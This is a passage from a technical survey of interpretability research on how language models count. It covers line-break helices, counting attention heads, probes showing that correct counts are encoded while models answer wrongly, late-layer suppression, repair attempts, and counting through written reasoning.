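In the stronger models, the average activations form a smooth curve. Public sparse autoencoders contain features that peak at particular counts, such as 62 in Llama 3.1 8B and 69 in Gemma 2 9B. Three components capture 94% to 98% of the variance, while in Haiku six capture 95%. The signal appears later than in Haiku, and never in the first two layers.

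In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the wrapping width of 150. This may result partly from the method, since the leading principal components of a smooth curve tend to be slow waves that roughly fit whatever range is sampled.

These results are all correlations, but in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how many characters the model's first predicted line break was from the correct position. At a line width of 150, removing the top three components of the count curve at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had little or no effect.

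They also trained a small set of additional weights to move the layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on the model's predictions. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct newlines brought it to 4.6.

Three other results from Todd and colleagues are evidence against crediting the neater helix for this improvement. When they copied only the three helix coordinates from the improved model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Training the model to make the plain count easier to read, with no helix, reduced the error to 7.9. Removing the three directions that their probes use to read the helix had little effect at widths up to 150, although removing the three principal components greatly harmed performance. The model evidently uses information about the count that the helix probes don't capture.

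A single helix also fits only a limited range of counts. It accounted for 69% of the variance in the original model's three probe readings for counts from 20 to 150, but 18% when the range extended to 300. In the extended range, the fitted helix would begin a second turn, but the model's curve does not.

### Counting down in other tasks

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes the boundary heads' method in a different task, in which Llama 3.1 70B Instruct writes sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards and one right at the end, much as Haiku's boundary heads cover different distances.

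The target can also be implicit. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama two random strings of equal length followed by a third, and it predicted that the third would end at about the same length. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, Llama predicted that the third would end at roughly the shorter length. Llama therefore stores the length at the closing mark, just as Haiku stores the line width at the newline.

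In these heads, the queries for the current position and the keys for the target length lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as Haiku's curves. In two of the three heads, each position matches the target length equal to it. The third head matches early positions to longer targets, which fits its activity early in the sentence.

To look for other uses of the attention heads in layer 18, the researchers built probes from the layer's attention outputs and ran them over ordinary text and chat logs. The probes responded near the ends of quoted tweets, DNA sequences, 64-character hashes and padded table cells. For most of these cases, the researchers did not test whether removing the heads would change the model's output.

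### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They chose other quantities that come in order, trained probes for each, and counted how many principal components the average activations needed. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Quantity | Best probe score | Components for 90% of the variance |
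|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth (0–10) | 53–57% | 1 |
| Table column (0–8) | 98–99.6% | 1 |
| Indentation level (0–5) | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Table row (0–14) | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten (0–8) | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

They classify bracket depth and table columns as successes because one component holds over 90% of the variance. This only weakly matches Haiku, whose curve bends so much that it needs six dimensions. For bracket depth in Gemma 2 2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical, and only depth 0 points in a different direction, so the single component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The probe for depth also scored at least 99% on its training data but little more than half that on new data.

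Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean one-dimensional codes appear when a model can read the quantity from the token itself, while quantities that depend on the surrounding text need more dimensions. But an opening bracket is the same token at any depth, so bracket depth, their first example, doesn't fit the explanation well. Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku also has ringing curves for the rows and columns of markdown tables, both of which depend on earlier tokens.

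The clearest failure is the size of numbers, meaning their power of ten. The averages need four or five components and show no clear order along them. None of the top sparse features rises or falls steadily with size in either Gemma model. The number helices don't conflict with this because they encode a number's value, not its power of ten.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each head's query matrix rearranges the distances between the average vectors, where 0 means no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's heads mostly kept the levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's highest score was 0.72, but the heads scrambled the order. A high score therefore doesn't mean a head is doing anything like Haiku's comparison of count and width. The measure also covers only the queries, so it can't show whether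 the head matches them with a second quantity in the keys.

Swapping the top three components between tokens with different values sharply lowered the probes' scores in every task, while swapping random directions usually had almost no effect. Bassi and Tomar did not check whether the swaps changed what the models wrote.

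## Counting on request: what the model encodes and what it answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a count to break lines without being asked for one. But many language models give a wrong number when asked how many letters are in a word or how many items are in a list, even when the list has about ten items. In 2026 several research groups offered much the same explanation, that the model's activations encode the right count but the model answers with a different number. The evidence for this is uneven, partly because a probe can sometimes predict the right count without reading a count.

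### What tokenization explains

The familiar explanation for counting errors is tokenization. Token IDs don't show spelling, so the model has to learn it from other text during training.

Models learn a good deal of spelling this way. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read how often a given letter occurs in a token. In the early layers of Qwen2.5 3B, the probes were right over 90% of the time on tokens that were not in the probes' training data. At the last token of a word, where the model has to combine several pieces, accuracy was still above 80%. The information is therefore present, although tokenization makes letters harder to count because the model has to learn each token's spelling and add up across tokens.

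The hiding of letters inside tokens also can't explain errors in counting whole words. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how many items were in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items. The lists held common English words, rare words, foreign words or random strings such as "7nyh5". In one example, 11 common words take 11 tokens, while 11 random strings take 49. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words. If splitting words into pieces caused the errors, the random strings should have been among the hardest to count. Random strings are also more distinctive, though, which may mask some loss of accuracy from the splitting.

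The same group gave Qwen2.5 32B lists in which one item had two words, such as "new york", to test whether it counts words instead of items. When the number of items was even, the model answered with the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and the number of words at most 12.5% of the time. Lists with an odd number of items are less informative. With 11 items, the model answered 12 85% of the time, but 12 is both the number of words and the answer it tends to give for 11 one-word items.

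### Wrong answers with a pattern

Many of the models in these studies repeatedly answer with particular numbers. A model that gradually lost track of a list should instead make scattered errors that grow with the list's length.

Datta and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered 1 to almost everything, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly. Versions trained to follow instructions mostly answered 1 or 2 and got around 40% right.

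Venkatesh asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 correctly answered 10. When "banana" replaced one "apple" in the middle of the list, the 3B version answered 10 and the 7B version answered 8, instead of 9.

Small changes to the prompt can remove the error. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, or when the question began with "how many". Llama 3.2 1B kept answering 8 for "cat", "the" and "X", but correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1 or 0.

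Ait Hou and colleagues gave every model the same 1,300 list prompts, so differences in the wrong answers come from the models. The gap in the table is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points across all item types. The last column describes errors on common words.

| Model | Right, common words | Right, random strings | Even–odd gap | Usual errors |
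|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | +10 | Too high |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | +40 | Nearby even numbers |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | +36 | Often 12 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | +39 | Lower even numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 | Too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | +24 | Too low, often 10 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | +5 | Middling numbers such as 8, 9 and 11 |

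When counting lists of common words, Qwen2.5 32B was right 100% of the time for 10 items, 5% for 11, 75% for 12, 25% for 13, 85% for 14 and 0% for 15. It tended to answer 12 when there were 11 items and 14 when there were 15. A limit on how finely attention can resolve long lists would not explain why 14 items were so much easier to count than 11.

The habits are distinctive enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models could identify the model 93% of the time. Habits can also differ within a model family. Gemma 2 9B, for example, lacks the 27B version's preference for even numbers and tends to give one fixed number for longer lists.

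Instruction training widened the even–odd gap on common words in Qwen2.5 32B from 47 points to 77. Ait Hou and colleagues searched a sample of OLMo's training data and found no excess of the wrong number the model gives most often, so the origin of these frequent wrong answers is unknown.

### Whether the probes read a count

The main evidence that these models encode the right count comes from probes. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on the last layer at the token where the answer begins. In the cases each model got wrong, the probe predicted the right count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels and 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common count. Probes trained to predict the model's own wrong answer did worse, at 40% to 76%.

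Venkatesh reports an even closer fit, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from layer 1 onwards in Llama 3.2 1B. But that probe used 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repeated words, from 3 to 15, and each word was one token. If the count is $n$ and the rest of the prompt has $c$ tokens, the last token is at position

$$p = n + c ,$$

with the same $c$ every time. A probe that read absolute position would do just as well as one that read the count. The probe failed on the embeddings, but this doesn't separate the two possibilities, because the last token has the same embedding in every prompt and position information appears only once attention has acted.

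Lists of equal length with different numbers of the repeated word would separate them, but the probe's 13 prompts included none.

Ait Hou and colleagues' probes have the same weakness. In their examples of common-word lists, each word is one token, so position again predicts the count. Their design includes a test on other kinds of item for Qwen2.5 32B, but the figures of 85% to 96% come only from common words. In another check, a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15. This would make sense if different features covered different ranges of counts, as in Haiku's character counts, but position can also be encoded this way.

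The model's answers probably don't depend on absolute position alone. When Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of filler before the list, Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell only from 100% to 90% for lists of five items, and from 5% to zero for lists of 13. Testing a probe on the same prompts would show whether the filler affects the probe as little as it affects the answers.

Letter counting suffers less from this problem. In the experiments of Datta and colleagues, the words vary and the test words are new to the probe, so the probe can't simply infer the answer from position. However, longer words contain more of most letters, which could explain part of a probe's success. A probe trained specifically on the letter i may also be reading a spelling fact that the model learned, such as that "distribution" has three i's, rather than a count it made for this question. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy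 stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information evidently gets lost before that point.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), which mainly studies Qwen3 8B, has the best controls. The model reads a passage and answers a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The number of cats, the number of other animals, the length of the passage and the spacing vary independently, so neither the position of the last token nor the total number of animals is enough to give the answer. A linear probe at the last token in layer 2, with its output rounded to the nearest whole number, was still right 96% of the time for counts from 1 to 9. The right count can therefore be present where the answer begins, at least in this model.

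Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, used patching and a tool called CountScope. They found that the activation at a single item carries a running count, which they could extract and transfer to another context. Small counts appear in lower layers and larger ones in higher layers. These results are better evidence for an internal counter than decoding alone. However, a working counter at the items doesn't explain why the model's final answer is wrong.

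Researchers make the same claim about counting objects in images. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on four vision-language models, mostly with pictures of one to nine objects on a white background. Most types of probe scored above 80%. *Counting Circuits* (2026) warns that a linear probe can reach 99% on simple synthetic images before the language model has processed them. When objects have a fixed size, the amount of white left in the picture is a good indicator of how many there are.

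### What happens in the last layers

When a model encodes the right count but gives the wrong answer, Venkatesh traces the error to MLPs about 85% to 93% of the way through the network, using the logit lens to see which number scores highest at each layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, that number changes from 12 before the MLP in layer 14 to 8 after it, for every tested list of 8 to 15 words.

For ten apples, the MLP replaces one wrong number with another, at least in the format the output layer reads, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting a correct count. Setting the MLP's output to zero corrected none of the errors. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and it now answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words.

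Llama 3.2 3B fits the explanation better. Here the logit lens shows 10 before the MLP in layer 26 and 14 after it, when the list has 10, 11 or 12 words. Replacing the MLP's output with its average over lists of different words gave these answers:

| Repeated words | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The answers now roughly follow the length of the list, so the MLP was interfering with useful information about length. That information does not seem to include an exact count, since half of the answers are still off by one.

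For letter counting, Datta and colleagues measured suppression at each layer as the probability of the model's chosen answer minus the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points.

The measure, which subtracts the right answer's probability from the wrong answer's, can suggest that the model suppresses the right answer even when it doesn't. It covers only cases where the model answered wrongly, so the gap has to be positive by the end. The gap can also widen while the right answer becomes more likely. For example, it grows from 5 to 20 percentage points if the wrong answer rises from 10% to 40% and the right one from 5% to 20%. Patching gives some independent evidence of suppression. One attention head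 in Qwen's last layer consistently lowered the right answer's score when the researchers inserted its activation from a prompt with that answer.

Ait Hou and colleagues studied two-digit answers by forcing the model to write the first digit, "1", and tracking the second digit through the layers. In sampled failures from two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B, the right digit was ahead in the middle layers and fell behind only in the late ones. This evidence is more convincing than a probe in one respect, because researchers can decode the right digit with the model's own output matrix, without training a new readout.

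Garcia proposes a different fault, which is that the output layer can't read the count from where the model stores it. The output matrix has one row for each token, and a digit's score is the dot product of its row with the final activation. In Qwen3 8B, the direction that a probe uses to read the count is almost at right angles to the rows for the digits, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.032 at any layer.

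But almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space this large. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} ,$$

which is about 0.012 for Qwen3 8B's 4,096 dimensions. The probe's average was 0.016, and Garcia's own test found no difference from random directions ($p = 0.79$). The count direction is therefore unrelated to the digit rows, rather than specially hidden from them.

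Garcia replies that quantities the model does output are better aligned. A probe for the model's predicted next token had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows. Training the digit rows on counting prompts also raised both accuracy and the rows' alignment with the count, while training them on sums like "3+4=7" raised neither. Garcia's own test on more natural prompts, such as "In the park, I saw ... How many dogs did I see?", is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory. The model answered 88.7% of them correctly, yet the cosine was only 0.015. Later layers can evidently convert a count into a digit without this alignment, so its absence alone can't explain the failures.

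### What the repairs repair

A repair is a stronger test than a probe if it changes what the model writes. The proposed repairs differ in how much they change and in what else they disturb:

| Repair | Improvement | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the nine digit rows (Garcia) | From 13.7% to 60.7% right when only digits can win | No right answers in freely generated text |
| Retrain part of attention (Garcia) | From 7.2% to 83.1% right in generated text | Trains 7.67 million weights on counting and related tasks |
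| Multiply a late MLP's output by −0.5 (Ait Hou and colleagues) | Fixes 20–25% of errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models | Fixes 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B; in Qwen2.5 32B, it broke 182 answers and fixed 84 |
| Steer towards the right count (Ait Hou and colleagues) | Fixes 28–43% of errors at best | Accuracy on answers Gemma had right fell from 100% to 35% |
| Steer towards the right count (El-Shangiti and colleagues) | From about 27% to 46% on one set of images | Tested on one small model; strong steering does harm |
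| Detect likely errors and ask again (El-Shangiti and colleagues) | 5.3 points on average, up to 15.6 | Needs a trained detector and a second answer |

Retraining the digit rows is less of a repair than it sounds. With all other weights fixed, the model's choice among the digits is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,9\}} W_k \cdot h ,$$

where $h$ is the final activation and $W_k$ is the row for digit $k$. Training these nine rows on labelled counts is the same thing as training a nine-way linear probe. The result shows again that the count is decodable, this time from the last layer, but not that the original model was one small step from the right answer.

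The repaired model got nothing right in free generation because it began with words, such as "Let's see, I need to count", and did not reach an answer within the few tokens allowed. The original model's scores depend just as much on the test. On synthetic counting prompts, it scored between 0.1% and 38.8% depending on the prompt format and token limit, and 91% in chat format with enough tokens to work towards an answer. Some apparent counting errors therefore occur because the model doesn't start its answer with a digit. The new rows work only for the kind of prompt used to train them. Inserting rows trained on synthetic passages reduced the chat-format score from 91% to 45.6%.

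The attention repair adds small trainable matrices to the parts of each layer that compute queries and values. It changes the generated answers, and on passages alone it reached 94.5% to 97% accuracy. But training attention on several hundred counting prompts could teach the model a better way to count, so this success doesn't show that the model already encoded the right answer. In one comparison, training only the MLPs worked better, with 96% accuracy against 63.5% for training queries and values. Yet the supposed misalignment remained in the MLP-trained model, where the logit lens still ranked the right digit 3,384th at the last layer, compared with 9th for the attention repair.

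Both kinds of steering have a simpler limitation: the researchers supply the right answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues add a multiple of

$$w_y - w_{\hat{y}}$$

to the activation, where $w_y$ is the probe's direction for the true count and $w_{\hat{y}}$ its direction for the model's answer. Random directions did not help, so the count directions do affect the output. An activation with no trace of the right count could respond in the same way, however. Ait Hou and colleagues similarly add the difference between the average activations for the right and wrong counts.

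A detector uses the model's activations to predict whether its first answer is wrong. If so, it triggers a prompt that calls the answer "definitely wrong" and asks again, without giving the right answer. For one four-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the most varied images from 34.6% to 50.2%. Asking again about every image did about as well, at 50.9%, so the second attempt mattered more than the detector for that model. For a one-billion-parameter model on the same images, asking again about every image lowered accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while using the detector raised it to 31.8%.

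Models that make similar counting errors may not respond to the same intervention. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 27B both favour even numbers, but reversing a late MLP helps only Qwen. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to predict the result for a new model, Mistral Small 24B, from how concentrated its wrong answers were. They expected almost no effect, but the intervention fixed 28% of the errors. Small samples were also misleading. On eight Gemma failures, the intervention had seemed to fix about 69%.

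### How far the results reach

Most of these models are small, and nearly all date from 2024 or 2025. The largest is Qwen2.5 72B, which the researchers ran in compressed 4-bit form. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on common-word lists rises from 58% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 32 billion and 86% at 72 billion. Letter counting did not improve with size in the models that Datta and colleagues tested, but the largest of those had only nine billion parameters.

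None of the four text studies tests a current frontier model, so they don't show how often such a model miscounts in one pass, or whether it has the same late-layer faults. Dai and Fan's survey of 205 models is broader, but it includes answers that follow written reasoning. Ordinary use is a poor guide too, because leading models can often reason in writing or run code before they answer. Even among the older models, the errors depend heavily on the prompt. The preference for even numbers persisted when Ait Hou and colleagues reworded the question or asked for the number of arguments to a software tool, but it disappeared in Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B when the models listed the items first.

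## Counting by writing out the steps

Writing a list before answering can help a model count, because each written token becomes input to the next pass. To answer in one pass, the model has to combine evidence about every item at the token where the answer begins. When it writes a list, it only has to find the next item at each step and keep track of how far it has got.

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) made an early version of this argument, using the task of counting the a's in "aababaa". A person goes through the string and adds one at each a, so each count depends on the one before. A transformer processes all the letters in parallel, and a single pass has too few layers for many such steps, while written reasoning can have as many steps as the string needs. The argument overstates the limit on a single pass, since an attention head can also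 get a count from a ratio. But that method loses precision as the count grows, while adding one remains easy.

In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), models saw one letter per conversational turn and had to say which of two letters had occurred more often. With reasoning on, the model went back over the letters and wrote intermediate counts, and the token where it answered attended to those counts. The input already contained all the information, but the counts put it in a form the model could use more easily.

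### Records scattered in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into passages from Paul Graham's essays, then asked models how many of these records each passage contained. The passages had 1 to 20 records and were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long. Twelve comparisons tested the difference between giving the total at once and writing a chain of thought first. Ten used the same model both ways, and two used separate versions of a model.

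In passages of 1,000 tokens, median one-pass accuracy was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. These texts are short, so the failures come mainly from the number of records. Averaged over all counts and lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Here are six of the twelve comparisons:

| Model | One pass | With reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 94% | 63 |
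| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 97% | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29% | 79% | 50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55% | 99% | 44 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28% | 60% | 31 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50% | 78% | 28 |

Qwen3 4B with reasoning did far better than any of the larger models without it. Reasoning also helped with order. When asked for, say, the seventh record in the passage, Qwen3 8B was right 13% of the time in one pass and 98% with reasoning.

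Models can get better at reasoning in one pass, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help.

### Reading all the records at once

To see what differs inside the models, Shan and colleagues studied Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. In one-pass mode, some heads at the answer token spread their attention over many records. The researchers scored each head by

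$$B = M\,\frac{e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j ,$$

where $M$ is the attention the head gives to all $N$ records together and $p_j$ is record $j$'s share of it. The quantity $e^H$ is the effective number of records attended to. A head that spends 60% of its attention evenly on five of ten records has $e^H = 5$ and a score of $0.6 \times 5/10 = 0.3$. In both models, the highest-scoring heads effectively covered about 80% of the records.

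The activation at the end of each record encodes a rough running count. A linear readout in Qwen had an $R^2$ of 0.91, which for these texts means a typical error of about 0.7 records, enough to confuse neighbouring counts about half the time. When the researchers instead matched each activation to the nearest of ten average activations, one for each count, they got the right count 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma.

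In Shan and colleagues' measurements at the answer token, neighbouring counts were about eight times harder to separate near 9 than near 2, relative to the noise. This was mostly because their averages moved closer together, to 6% of their spacing near 2 in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The noise fell in Qwen and rose by only a quarter in Gemma. Shan and colleagues suggest that noise accumulates as a head gathers more records, but these measurements point to a different cause, or at least an additional one.

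The broad heads affect the answer. Removing 32 of them at the answer token changed Qwen's answer by an average of 55% of the true count, while removing random heads from the same layers changed it by 4%. In Gemma, removing six broad heads changed the answer by 25%, compared with 6% for random heads.

Steering along the decoded count direction failed. The researchers shifted the activations at the last record up or down along it in ten texts, each with three records that the models had counted correctly. Gemma's answers never changed. Upward shifts at layers 19 and 21 changed seven of Qwen's answers, but six of those dropped from 3 to 2. Shifts along random directions also lowered some answers.

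This is weaker evidence against the direction than it may seem. Neither model could count the ten-record test texts, so the researchers fitted the direction on ten-record texts and tested it on texts with three. They also changed only the last record, so the answer token could still attend to the others.

### Fetching one record at a time

With reasoning on, the model uses different heads. Just before it writes each item, these heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage. In one Qwen example, about 90% of a single head's attention to records went to the next record at each of three successive steps.

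The activations in the written list can also separate the counts much better, though the size of the difference depends on which lists one includes. The table shows how often matching to the nearest average gave the right count, where guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| What the activation should identify | Qwen, one pass | Qwen, reasoning | Gemma, one pass | Gemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
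| Running count, only correct and fully numbered lists of ten | 46% | 98% | not tested | not tested |
| Running count, all texts | 46% | 59% | 40% | 72% |
| Final count, at the answer | 67% | 100% | 58% | 70% |
| Final count, with flowers instead of cities | 50% | 98% | 43% | 70% |

The 98% comes from lists in which the model had written the number beside each item, so the activation may partly reflect that written number. Across all texts, the advantage in Qwen shrinks to 13 points. The last row uses averages from texts about cities to read counts in texts about flowers. One-pass counts became harder to read this way, while counts after reasoning were about as easy to read as before.

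Removing the heads that fetch the next record makes models fail more often to write the right next item in a list. Shan and colleagues removed 128 of Qwen's 1,152 heads from one step onwards, which raised the failure rate by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 for random heads. In Gemma, removing six heads raised it by 80 points, compared with 7 for random heads. Each figure comes from ten texts. Qwen has considerable redundancy, since it still wrote the right next item in at least nine cases out of ten with 64 of the heads removed. Gemma did so in only one case out of ten with just one head removed.

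To test whether the written items encode how far the model has got, the researchers used lists without numbers and copied activations from one item to another. For example, when they replaced the fifth item's activations with the sixth's, the model tended to skip the sixth record and write the seventh. Transfers like this caused a skip in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma, and the model almost always continued correctly to the record after that. When the researchers copied an item's own activations back into place, Qwen skipped a record in none of its trials and Gemma in two. Replacing a later item's activations with an earlier item's usually made the model repeat a record it had just written.

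Shan and colleagues interpret the copied activations as a counter. But the activations also contain the record's city and score, so they could instead mark the model's place in the passage. If the model has just written "Seoul", it could find Seoul in the passage and move on to the next record without keeping a count.

The model gets the total mainly from its written reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, setting the activations at the original records to zero left accuracy unchanged, at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Setting the activations at the reasoning to zero lowered accuracy to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. If the reasoning contains a numbered list, the model may only need to copy the last number.

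It doesn't depend on them, though. With thinking mode off, Qwen wrote plain bulleted lists when asked and gave the right total for all 100 test texts. Qwen still has to count the items in one pass at the end of such a list, but they are now close together and in the same format.

The researchers also trained two small transformers from scratch to count three chosen letters in 256 shuffled characters. The model that first listed each match reached 95% accuracy, and the one that answered immediately reached 21%. In the more accurate model, the running count could be read from the listed items at most 34% of the time. A model can therefore produce a correct total without distinct running counts, although the experiment used only one training run per model.

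### How small errors add up

A list is only right if every step is right. If each step fails independently with probability $g$, the chance of a correct count of $N$ records is

$$(1-g)^N .$$

With $g = 2\%$, this gives 90% for 5 records, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50. To count 50 records correctly 90% of the time, the model would need to fail at only about one step in 500. The same compounding affects agents that work through many steps. (The shortcut $1-Ng$ gives 90%, 60% and 0% for the three lengths, so it is only useful when $Ng$ is small.)

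Shan and colleagues fitted this formula, with an allowance for errors unrelated to the count, to the median accuracy of the twelve comparisons. For counts left out of the fit, the formula's predictions were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. The good fit doesn't show that steps fail independently, because the researchers inferred $g$ from wrong totals without observing the failed steps, and a missed record can cancel out one that the model lists twice.

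The estimate also applies only to the text length it was fitted on, because $g$ rises with length. When the researchers assumed a linear rise and extrapolated from 20,000 tokens to between 25,000 and 100,000, the predictions were off by 44 points for Qwen3 32B and 18 for Gemma 4 31B.

### Splitting a list and adding the parts

A model can take fewer and larger steps if the list comes in parts. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, gave models lists that repeated one word, such as "apple". In half the tests, vertical bars divided the list into parts of 6 to 9 items for open models and 15 to 25 for stronger closed models. The models either gave only the total or wrote out steps first. For a divided list, they wrote the count of each part and then added the counts.

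| Model and length of list | Plain list, total only | Plain list, steps | Divided list, total only | Divided list, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

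For most models, asking for step-by-step counting and adding bars to the list helped when combined, but either one alone made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either one, perhaps because it reasons before its visible answer anyway.

The researchers traced the method in Qwen2.5 7B. They decoded the activation at each item by copying it into a blank counting prompt and reading the model's answer. The running count restarted after every bar, so the last item or comma of a part held that part's count. Setting the activations there to zero made the model much less likely to give the right count for that part. The model moves these counts to the written steps mainly through attention heads in layer 22. One head in that layer mattered most for this transfer, and another mattered most for the final sum.

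Hasani and colleagues tested the addition by swapping activations between two sets of written steps. One set reported counts of 7, 4 and 8 for its three parts, totaling 19, and the other reported 5, 6 and 3, totaling 14. Swapping the second part's activations in layers 18 to 24 changed the totals to 21 and 12, the correct sums after swapping the 4 and the 6.

The restarting count also explains some of the errors a model makes when it has to give the total for a divided list immediately. In 44% of Llama 3 8B's errors on lists of 11 to 30 items, the model's answer was exactly the size of the largest part.

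When models did write the steps, most errors were in the counts of the parts. Llama added its own part counts correctly 96% of the time, but the counts themselves were right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy fell more on longer lists than the added parts alone would explain. Llama was right on 84% of lists of 11 to 20 items, which have about two parts. If each part were equally reliable in longer lists, it would be right on about 59% of lists with six parts, but it scored 26% on lists of 41 to 50 items. The model may have trouble finding the right part, since all the parts repeat the same word and differ only in order and size.

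The method also needs someone to divide the list into parts that the model can count reliably. If a program does this by putting a bar after every few items, it could just as easily count the items.

### What writing does not fix

Without bars or other landmarks, writing out the count may not help at all. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, using strings of identical items. The median change in how far a model could count was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They argue that a written count has to refer to a place in the text. After a model writes "20 so far", nothing distinguishes the twentieth "a" from the twenty-first, so it can't tell where to resume. By contrast, a model can find a city record again by its name. Some individual models did gain or lose a lot with reasoning on.

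Copying the items out does not fully solve this problem either. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such a string. Both copied perfectly up to a few hundred items, then began to make mistakes.

Even when all the items are distinct, the model still has to find each one. When Gemma 4 E4B counted five records in passages of 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised its accuracy from 37% in one pass to 100%. In passages of 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised it only from 33% to 43%.

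Reasoning can also introduce new failures. Shan and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B 100,000-token passages that each contained a single record, without the adjustment that extends its native context window of 32,768 tokens. The model answered correctly in 22 of 30 cases in one pass, but in only 14 of 30 with reasoning. Twelve of the 16 failures with reasoning hit the limit of 4,096 output tokens. In nine of those, the model was repeating phrases, and in the other three it was still listing years, scores, paragraph numbers or supposed records.

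## Why learned procedures fail on longer problems

Length generalization means solving problems longer than any seen in training, and language models often fail at it. A person who knows column addition can add longer numbers with the same method, given more time. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit addition.

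A longer problem is one that takes more steps to solve, which is different from a longer text. A 100-digit sum takes more steps than a 20-digit sum because it has more digits to match and more carries to pass along. Putting 10,000 tokens of unrelated text before the 20-digit sum makes the text longer but adds no steps to the sum.

### What goes wrong past the training length

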